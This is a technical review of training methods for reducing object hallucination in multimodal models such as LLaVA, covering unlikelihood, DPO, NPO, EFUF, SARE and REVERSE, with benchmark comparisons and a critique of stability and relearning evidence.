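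Wei and colleagues suggest that their method performed better because of the critic's explanations and the lack of a KL constraint. The explanations appear only after the first caption, so they can improve first answers only indirectly, through the weights that all turns share. Dialogues built from the rule-based score contain no explanations. Training one model on these and another on the dialogues with explanations would help separate the effect of the explanations from that of the ordering, though the two scores also select different captions. Adding a KL constraint to their loss would test whether its absence mattered.

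The effect of the weights is also hard to separate from that of the penalty. The same score reinforces good captions and penalises poor ones, so a model could improve by imitating the better captions more strongly. The α experiment varies the size of the penalty but keeps the likelihood weights, and it includes no version that weights all captions equally.

Tuning may also have favored Wei and colleagues' method. The main experiments use the values of α and the score gap that did best on DetailCaps and HallusionBench, two of the four tests in the comparison. On a third, LLaVA-Bench, the method scored lower than LiPO. Wei and colleagues do not report β for DPO or any search for good settings for either baseline. If they used the same learning rate for every method, that rate may have suited their method better than the others.

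Other experiments suggest that the DPO baseline was weak. In *MCM-DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO on human-corrected answers reduced the share of LLaVA-1.6's AMBER descriptions that contained hallucinations from 48.6% to 38.9%, with no loss of coverage. A version with additional comparisons between images and texts reduced it to 27.9%. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) compared several versions on Qwen2-VL-2B. The share of descriptions with hallucinations was 39.9% with ordinary DPO, and 17.5% and 16.1% with two refined versions. Because results vary this much between versions of DPO, a single baseline is a poor basis for judging preference training.

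Preference training can also reward completeness, which ordinary DPO often reduces. *Painting with Words* breaks each caption into small statements, checks them with other models, and rewards both the share of statements that are correct and the total number of statements. After reinforcement learning with PPO, hallucinations on a version of MMHal-Bench fell by a relative 40.5%. The corresponding reductions for reflective unlikelihood are 13% for the 7B model and 10% for the 13B. The starting models differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they do show that preference training can do better than DPO and LiPO on LLaVA's own captions.

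### No replication yet

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a replication or a test of reflective unlikelihood on a newer multimodal model. Replication is difficult because Wei and colleagues' project page still lists the dataset, model and code as coming soon.

Research on newer models has mostly compared versions of DPO with each other. *DA-DPO* (2026), which adjusts DPO according to each pair's difficulty, includes a small experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 50,000 examples. The share of AMBER descriptions with hallucinations fell from 48.8% to 42.3%, but coverage fell from 68.0% to 57.6%, and the POPE score dropped from 88.6 to 80.6. Reflective unlikelihood had nearly the opposite effect on LLaVA on DetailCaps, where the captions covered more but a smaller share of their content matched the references. A useful comparison on a newer model would have to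 report both hallucination and coverage for first answers, and give each method equal access to a critic.

Unlikelihood training has continued to develop, though for text-only reasoning. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, a model writes a prompt for each problem, meant to induce flawed reasoning. The method then compares the model's token probabilities with and without that prompt, and penalises only the tokens that the prompt makes unusually likely. A KL penalty keeps the other tokens close to their earlier probabilities. Reflective unlikelihood training neither selects tokens this way nor uses such a KL penalty.

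## Stability during training and afterwards

A better first caption is worth less if the training behind it is erratic, damages the model's other abilities or soon wears off. A claim that a method is "stable" can refer to any of these, so it helps to separate them:

- Training stays on course if the loss and the scores change without sudden collapse, and repeated runs end in about the same place.
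- The model keeps its abilities if it still writes fluently and answers other kinds of questions as well as before.
- The suppression lasts if hallucinations stay rare after someone trains the model further, for example to adapt it to a new task.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model can write badly even if its loss curve was smooth during training, and a fluent model can start hallucinating again after a little more training.

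### The claim of stable training

Wei and colleagues claim that their method handles many kinds of preference data "while maintaining stable training", but their preprint contains no loss curves, repeated runs or error bars for their method or the two baselines. It therefore gives no basis for comparing how stably the methods train.

The good results at α = 10, the strongest penalty tested, suggest that the loss did not diverge. But the run was short, which left little time for instability to develop, and the paper does not report a longer one.

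Wei and colleagues report small gains on LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4o's coherence rating also rose from 9.78 to 9.87 out of 10 for the 7B model, but it fell slightly for the 13B model. These results show no serious damage to other abilities, though small language errors could easily go unnoticed in ratings so close to the maximum. They do not report results on MME, the general perception test on which Lim and colleagues found that a 13B model scored lower after DPO. Nor do Wei and colleagues test whether the improvement survives further training.

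### How a penalty reaches correct words

The beach caption has 21 words, one of which, "birds", names an object that isn't in the image. Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "birds" a probability of 0.67 and the other words an average of 0.8. An unlikelihood penalty on the whole caption applies a push to each word equal to its probability, so "birds" receives 0.67 and the other twenty words receive a total of 16. About 96% of the push lands on words that are mostly harmless.

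Good captions push many of the same words back up, but a penalty that reached fewer correct words would need less of that help.

*Negative Self-Distillation* (September 2026), which deals with text-only reasoning, warns that the unlikelihood loss and its gradients explode on tokens the model is sure of. The loss does grow without limit, from 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 to 6.9 at 0.999, but the paper's appendix shows that the gradient with respect to a token's logit equals the token's probability, which can't exceed 1. The greater danger is that many strong gradients on routine tokens add up over a long answer.

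The paper's remedy is to pass the loss through a sigmoid, which turns −log(1 − p) into

1/(2 − p).

This stays between 0.5 and 1. Its push on the token's logit is p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², compared here with that of the ordinary unlikelihood loss:

| Probability of the token | Unlikelihood | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.67 ("birds") | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.074 |
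| 0.98 ("edge" after "the water's") | 0.98 | 0.019 |

The bounded push is strongest at a probability of two-thirds and weakens above that, so "birds" gets nearly seven times the push on "edge". But a false word with a probability of 0.98 would be pushed just as weakly as "edge". This matters for hallucination because the errors a model is most confident about may be the ones that most need correcting.

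The bound works alongside the method's misleading prompt, which selects the tokens to penalise, and its KL term, which has a weight of 0.01. For a token that the model has written, the paper gives this term as

q log(q/p),

where q is the token's probability under the frozen starting model. Its gradient always pushes the token up, with a strength of q(1 − p) before weighting, so in practice it works much like a weak likelihood reward. Without it, training went off course. The trained Qwen3-4B swung towards and away from the starting model and collapsed at around the 120th step. Choosing the tokens carefully and bounding the loss were not enough by themselves.

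The full method raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.0 for the 8B model. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the sigmoid, because the main text plots loss and gradient sizes but includes no comparison with a model trained on the ordinary unlikelihood loss. It is also unclear whether the method finds real mistakes, because an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked almost as well as a prompt designed to cause errors. Similarly, Welleck and colleagues reduced repetition in a control that penalised random tokens.

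### Penalising ten tokens per answer

A text-only method from October 2026 is even more selective. *Pivot-SD* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its positions in order of confidence rather than from left to right. Some tokens determine much of what is filled in later. The researchers measure this influence by how much each new token reduces the model's average uncertainty about the positions still blank, and they call the ten tokens with the largest reductions pivots.

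Training raises the likelihood of the pivots if the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, training applies the unlikelihood loss to the pivots and no loss to the rest of the answer. Kim and colleagues keep this loss finite by capping token probabilities just below 1. In most software, such a cap blocks the gradient above the limit, so the loss would have no effect on the tokens the model is most certain about.

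They tested the choice of tokens on LLaDA-8B, using 200 training questions and four attempts at each. The first two columns are for mathematics tests and the last two for programming.

| Tokens that receive the reward or penalty | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.4 | 75.1 | 32.3 | 43.1 |
| Pivots | 37.5 | 79.5 | 40.4 | 47.1 |
| All blank positions at the same steps | 35.0 | 74.4 | 36.8 | 44.5 |
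| Tokens from random steps | 29.9 | 76.5 | 39.0 | 44.8 |
| Pivots of right answers only, no penalty | 32.2 | 72.5 | 35.4 | 43.7 |

Spreading the loss over all blank positions gave results between 2.5 and 5.1 points worse than using pivots alone, but the model still beat the untrained one on three of the four tests. Without the penalty, most of the improvement disappeared.

The right strength for the penalty, however, varied widely between tasks. Kim and colleagues gave it a weight of 5 on GSM8K, 1 on MATH and only 0.02 on programming, where the training problems differed from the test problems and they feared suppressing too much. For the first three kinds of training in the table, the results are averages of three runs, each with newly drawn questions. Wei and colleagues lack this kind of evidence that training is stable.

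Pivots would not transfer directly to captions, because an influential word is not necessarily false. "Beach" may be correct and determine much of a description, while a hallucinated "birds" at the end of the sentence influences nothing. To penalise only hallucinations, a method has to check the words against the image.

### Finding the false clause with CLIP

*EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) automates this check. CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's image encoder, also has a text encoder, so it can score how well a phrase matches an image. For each object in a caption, EFUF scores many small windows of the image and keeps the best match.

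They tried this on 200 captions in which they had labelled the objects by hand. In LLaVA's captions, real objects had an average score of 28.6 and hallucinated ones 26.1. Because the two groups overlap heavily, EFUF treats objects that score above 32 as real and those below 23 as hallucinated, and leaves out the rest. For LLaVA, only 1.6% of the objects above 32 were hallucinated, and 1.7% of those below 23 were real.

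Training then minimises

L(real) − λ₁ L(hallucinated) + λ₂ L(whole answers),

where L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The first term trains on clauses that contain a real object. The second applies gradient ascent to clauses with a hallucinated object, using the text before the clause only as context. The third trains on complete answers whose objects have a high average score, which helps the model to keep writing connected text.

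Using punctuation to mark clause boundaries is crude, because one clause can mention several objects. In the beach caption, the clause with the birds is "with a surfboard beside her and several birds at the water's edge", so gradient ascent would lower the probability of the surfboard as well as the birds. If the surfboard scored above 32, the same clause would also count as describing a real object, which the published definitions allow. With a λ₁ of 0.3, a value used in later work on LLaVA, the two terms would then add up to a net reward for the birds.

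An experiment with MiniGPT-4, another early multimodal model, separates the effects of the terms. The values in the first column come from human judges, and the perplexity was computed with GPT-2. Ordinary perplexity cannot be below 1, so Xing and colleagues must have rescaled it, but a lower value still means more fluent text.

| Training | Captions with a hallucination | CHAIRs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
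| None | 69% | 45.9% | 0.134 |
| Reward and penalty on whole answers | 56% | 42.4% | 0.120 |
| Reward and penalty on clauses | 39% | 36.1% | 0.170 |
| Reward on whole answers, no penalty | 58% | 44.1% | 0.120 |
| EFUF, with all three terms | 45% | 38.9% | 0.121 |

Training on clauses alone gave the fewest hallucinations, but the model wrote in fragments that people could hardly read. Adding complete answers restored its fluency but slightly increased hallucinations. Targeting the false clause therefore made the penalty more effective, but the model needed training on complete answers to stay fluent. The version that penalised whole answers stayed fluent too, presumably because it was also trained on good whole answers.

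### Why gradient ascent collapses

Xing and colleagues added the protective terms because gradient ascent alone can leave a model unable to write coherent sentences. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, helps explain why.

Gradient ascent minimises log p(b), the log-likelihood of a bad answer b. The derivative of this loss with respect to log p(b) is always 1, however unlikely b becomes. Training therefore keeps changing the model's weights long after b has been suppressed, and the model uses the same weights to produce ordinary sentences.

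NPO starts from the DPO loss, drops the preferred answer and rescales what remains:

(2/β) log(1 + (p(b)/q(b))^β),

where q(b) is the answer's likelihood under the reference model. The derivative with respect to log p(b) is now

w = 2(p(b)/q(b))^β / (1 + (p(b)/q(b))^β).

At the start p(b) and q(b) are equal, so w = 1 and the two methods push equally hard. After that they differ. With β = 0.1:

| Fall in the answer's log-likelihood | Gradient ascent | NPO |
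|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.01 |

A fall of 20 in log-probability is modest for a 100-token caption, since each token need only become about 18% less probable. By then, NPO's gradient weight w has already fallen by three-quarters. As β approaches zero, w stays close to 1 for longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

The downward push on a single word's logit is 1 − p under gradient ascent and w(1 − p) under NPO, where p is the word's probability and w is NPO's weight. For a routine word like "edge", with a probability of 0.98, gradient ascent at first gives a push of only 0.02. But because the model's weights are shared, pushes on other words can also lower the probability of "edge". If it falls to 0.5, the push from gradient ascent grows to 0.5, which lowers the probability further. Under NPO, w may have shrunk enough by then to limit the harm.

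The main danger with gradient ascent is therefore a long training run, while unlikelihood training can do harm from the first updates because it penalizes routine words most strongly at the start. DPO's sigmoid factor also dampens updates, but it does not rule out likelihood displacement.

Xing and colleagues also compared EFUF with released models that other groups trained with RLHF and DPO. HA-DPO and POVID are forms of DPO. GQA is a benchmark of questions about everyday images.

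| Model | Captions with a hallucination | Perplexity | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 42% | 0.139 | 1,491 | 63.0 |
| with RLHF | 40% | 0.126 | 1,212 | 48.4 |
| with HA-DPO | 28% | 0.148 | 1,441 | 61.2 |
| with POVID | 29% | 0.233 | 1,438 | 61.9 |
| with EFUF | 24% | 0.129 | 1,468 | 63.2 |

EFUF preserved the model's abilities about as well as any of the preference methods, and POVID shows that DPO can damage fluency too. The table is less useful for comparing the losses themselves, because each group used its own training data. The RLHF model also started from a different fine-tuned version of LLaVA, which may explain its low scores on MME and GQA.

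The comparison at least shows that gradient ascent need not ruin a model with enough protection. EFUF also used less compute, taking 3 GPU hours on MiniGPT-4, while Xing and colleagues put DPO methods at 8 to 16 and RLHF at 20.

### Giving false words no weight

Training can also ignore false words, which avoids the risk of penalizing them. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called REVERSE. The training data contain 6.8 million question-and-answer pairs, 2.9 million of them with deliberately false answers. A special marker opens each important phrase, and one of two others closes it to show whether the phrase is true or false.

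Tokens inside a false phrase have a weight of zero in the loss, so training neither rewards nor penalises them. The model still learns to write the marker that follows a false phrase, and so learns to recognise false phrases. Every active term in the loss is an ordinary likelihood term, so the runaway suppression that gradient ascent can cause cannot occur.

While the model answers a question, the software monitors the probability of the "false" marker. If that probability passes a threshold, the software goes back to an earlier point and tries again, up to 50 times. The table shows what each part contributed to LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions on AMBER.

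| Version | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| with training only | 36.3% | 53.2% |
| and repeated attempts | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| and a hint about the doubtful phrase | 30.4% | 52.2% |

Training alone hardly changed how often the model hallucinated. This would be expected if leaving false words out of the loss doesn't remove the model's tendency to produce them. Almost all the improvement came from checking phrases as the model wrote them. Lowering the threshold tenfold reduced the share of descriptions with hallucinations to 10.2%, but coverage, the share of labelled objects mentioned, fell to 26.9%, about half its previous level.

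Wu and colleagues considered banning the words of a rejected phrase on the next attempt but decided against it, because a ban often removed harmless words such as "a" or "the" and spoiled the sentence.

### Do the hallucinations come back?

In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether the suppression of hallucinations lasts. They trained models with EFUF, then fine-tuned them again on 60, 100 or 140 samples of the data that had induced hallucinations, a procedure called relearning. Separately, they fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 ordinary samples from the original training data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

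They also developed SARE, which uses the same data and the same three terms as EFUF but computes the penalty differently. The table gives CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for mPLUG-Owl-7B, another early open model.

| Stage | LLaVA, EFUF | LLaVA, SARE | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4% | 49.4% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| After the method | 41.8% | 34.4% | 43.6% | 37.3% |
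| 60 relearning samples | 45.8% | 34.6% | 50.5% | 42.3% |
| 100 samples | 46.5% | 35.4% | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| 140 samples | 48.9% | 34.6% | 59.1% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.2% | 37.9% | 58.6% | 47.2% |

On LLaVA, training on 140 samples undid nearly all of EFUF's gain but barely changed SARE's result. Ordinary fine-tuning also undid most of EFUF's gain, which matters more in practice because developers often adapt a model to new tasks without intending to bring back its old errors.

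SARE did less well on mPLUG-Owl. Its hallucination rate rose by 8.5 points after relearning on 140 samples, compared with 15.5 for EFUF. These increases reversed about a quarter of SARE's improvement and 60% of EFUF's.

The relapse looks much smaller in a human check of 100 captions. For LLaVA with EFUF, the share with a hallucination rose from 24% to 29% after 140 samples, still far below the original 42%. That difference of five captions could be due to chance. The starting figures are also in some doubt, because the human results for the original models and for EFUF before relearning are identical to those Xing and colleagues published two years earlier, for both LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. The CHAIR scores differ between the two papers, so Fang and colleagues may have reused the older human results. In that case, different judges produced the 24% and the 29%.

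### A flatter place to stop

Two models can suppress "birds" equally well and still differ in how easily the word returns. Suppose both give it a probability of 0.05, but a small change in the weights raises this to 0.5 in one model and 0.08 in the other. The second model is much more likely to stay accurate after further training. Fang and colleagues describe the fragile model as being in a sharp minimum of the loss and the robust one as being in a flat minimum.

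SARE looks for the flat kind by simulating a relapse at every step:

- It computes g, the gradient of the log-likelihood of the hallucinated clauses with respect to the weights.
- It moves the weights temporarily by ρg/|g|, a step of length ρ = 0.05 in the direction that makes those clauses more likely fastest.
- It computes the gradient-ascent penalty at this worse position and applies the resulting update to the original weights.

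The two protective terms use the original weights throughout. For a small ρ, the quantity that SARE lowers is approximately

log-likelihood of the hallucinated clauses + ρ|g|.

The second part is large where the likelihood of the false clauses changes steeply with the weights, so training favours weights where it changes slowly. The extra computation makes each step take only 7% longer than in EFUF.

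The results fit this explanation but do not confirm it. Fang and colleagues did not measure flatness, which takes a great deal of computation for a model of this size. They inferred it from resistance to relearning, which is what flatness is supposed to explain. "Minimum" is also a loose term here, since the log-likelihood of a false clause has no lower bound. The protective terms and the short training run limit how far it falls.

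SARE's own training does not look especially steady. On mPLUG-Owl, hallucinations kept falling after the first pass through the data, but the model's POPE score dropped sharply, so it was losing the ability to recognise objects. The method is also sensitive to the weight of the penalty, λ₁. These are the results for LLaVA:

| λ₁ | CHAIRs | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.0% | 87.9 |
| 0.2 | 30.2% | 73.4 |
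| 0.3 | 29.1% | 85.9 |
| 0.4 | 50.4% | 89.3 |

Fang and colleagues attribute the bad result at 0.4 to a collapse of the model's probabilities. But the scores at that setting closely resemble those of the original LLaVA, including its 42% hallucination rate in the human check and its word overlap with human captions, so the model seems to have barely changed rather than collapsed. Why a slightly heavier penalty would have so little effect is unclear.

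The main results also use the setting of 0.3, but their CHAIRs is 34.4% rather than 29.1%. If both tests used 1,600 images, random selection of images would seldom produce a gap this large. The gap is over two-thirds the size of the 7.4-point difference between SARE and EFUF, so repeated training runs would be needed to tell how much of that difference is reliable.

### The missing test for unlikelihood and DPO

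Fang and colleagues tested only EFUF and SARE under relearning. They included DPO and NPO only in comparisons of general ability and training time. Wei and colleagues did not train their model further, so neither paper shows how long suppression by unlikelihood or by DPO would last.

Yin and colleagues' argument about text models is a reason to expect trouble with unlikelihood training, because its push against unwanted material fades and may leave that material easy to recover. The reward-weighted version stops lowering the probability of "birds" at 0.09 if the caption scores 5 out of 10. To return to 0.67, the logit of "birds" would have to rise by about 3 relative to the alternatives. If gradient ascent had lowered the probability to 0.001, the logit would have to rise by about 7.6.

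Hallucinations came back in models trained with EFUF even though it uses gradient ascent, whose push does not weaken as a word's probability falls. How far a method lowers a word's probability is therefore a poor guide to how long the effect lasts. Which layers are trained may also matter. Fang and colleagues changed only the layers that carry image features into the language model, whereas Wei and colleagues changed the language model and left those layers alone. A few samples might undo one kind of change more easily than the other.

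A fair test would train LLaVA-1.5-7B with each loss on the same captions, stop each run at the same hallucination rate, and then give every model the same 140 relearning samples. It should also include the original model, to show how much those samples raise hallucinations in a model that hasn't been trained to suppress them.
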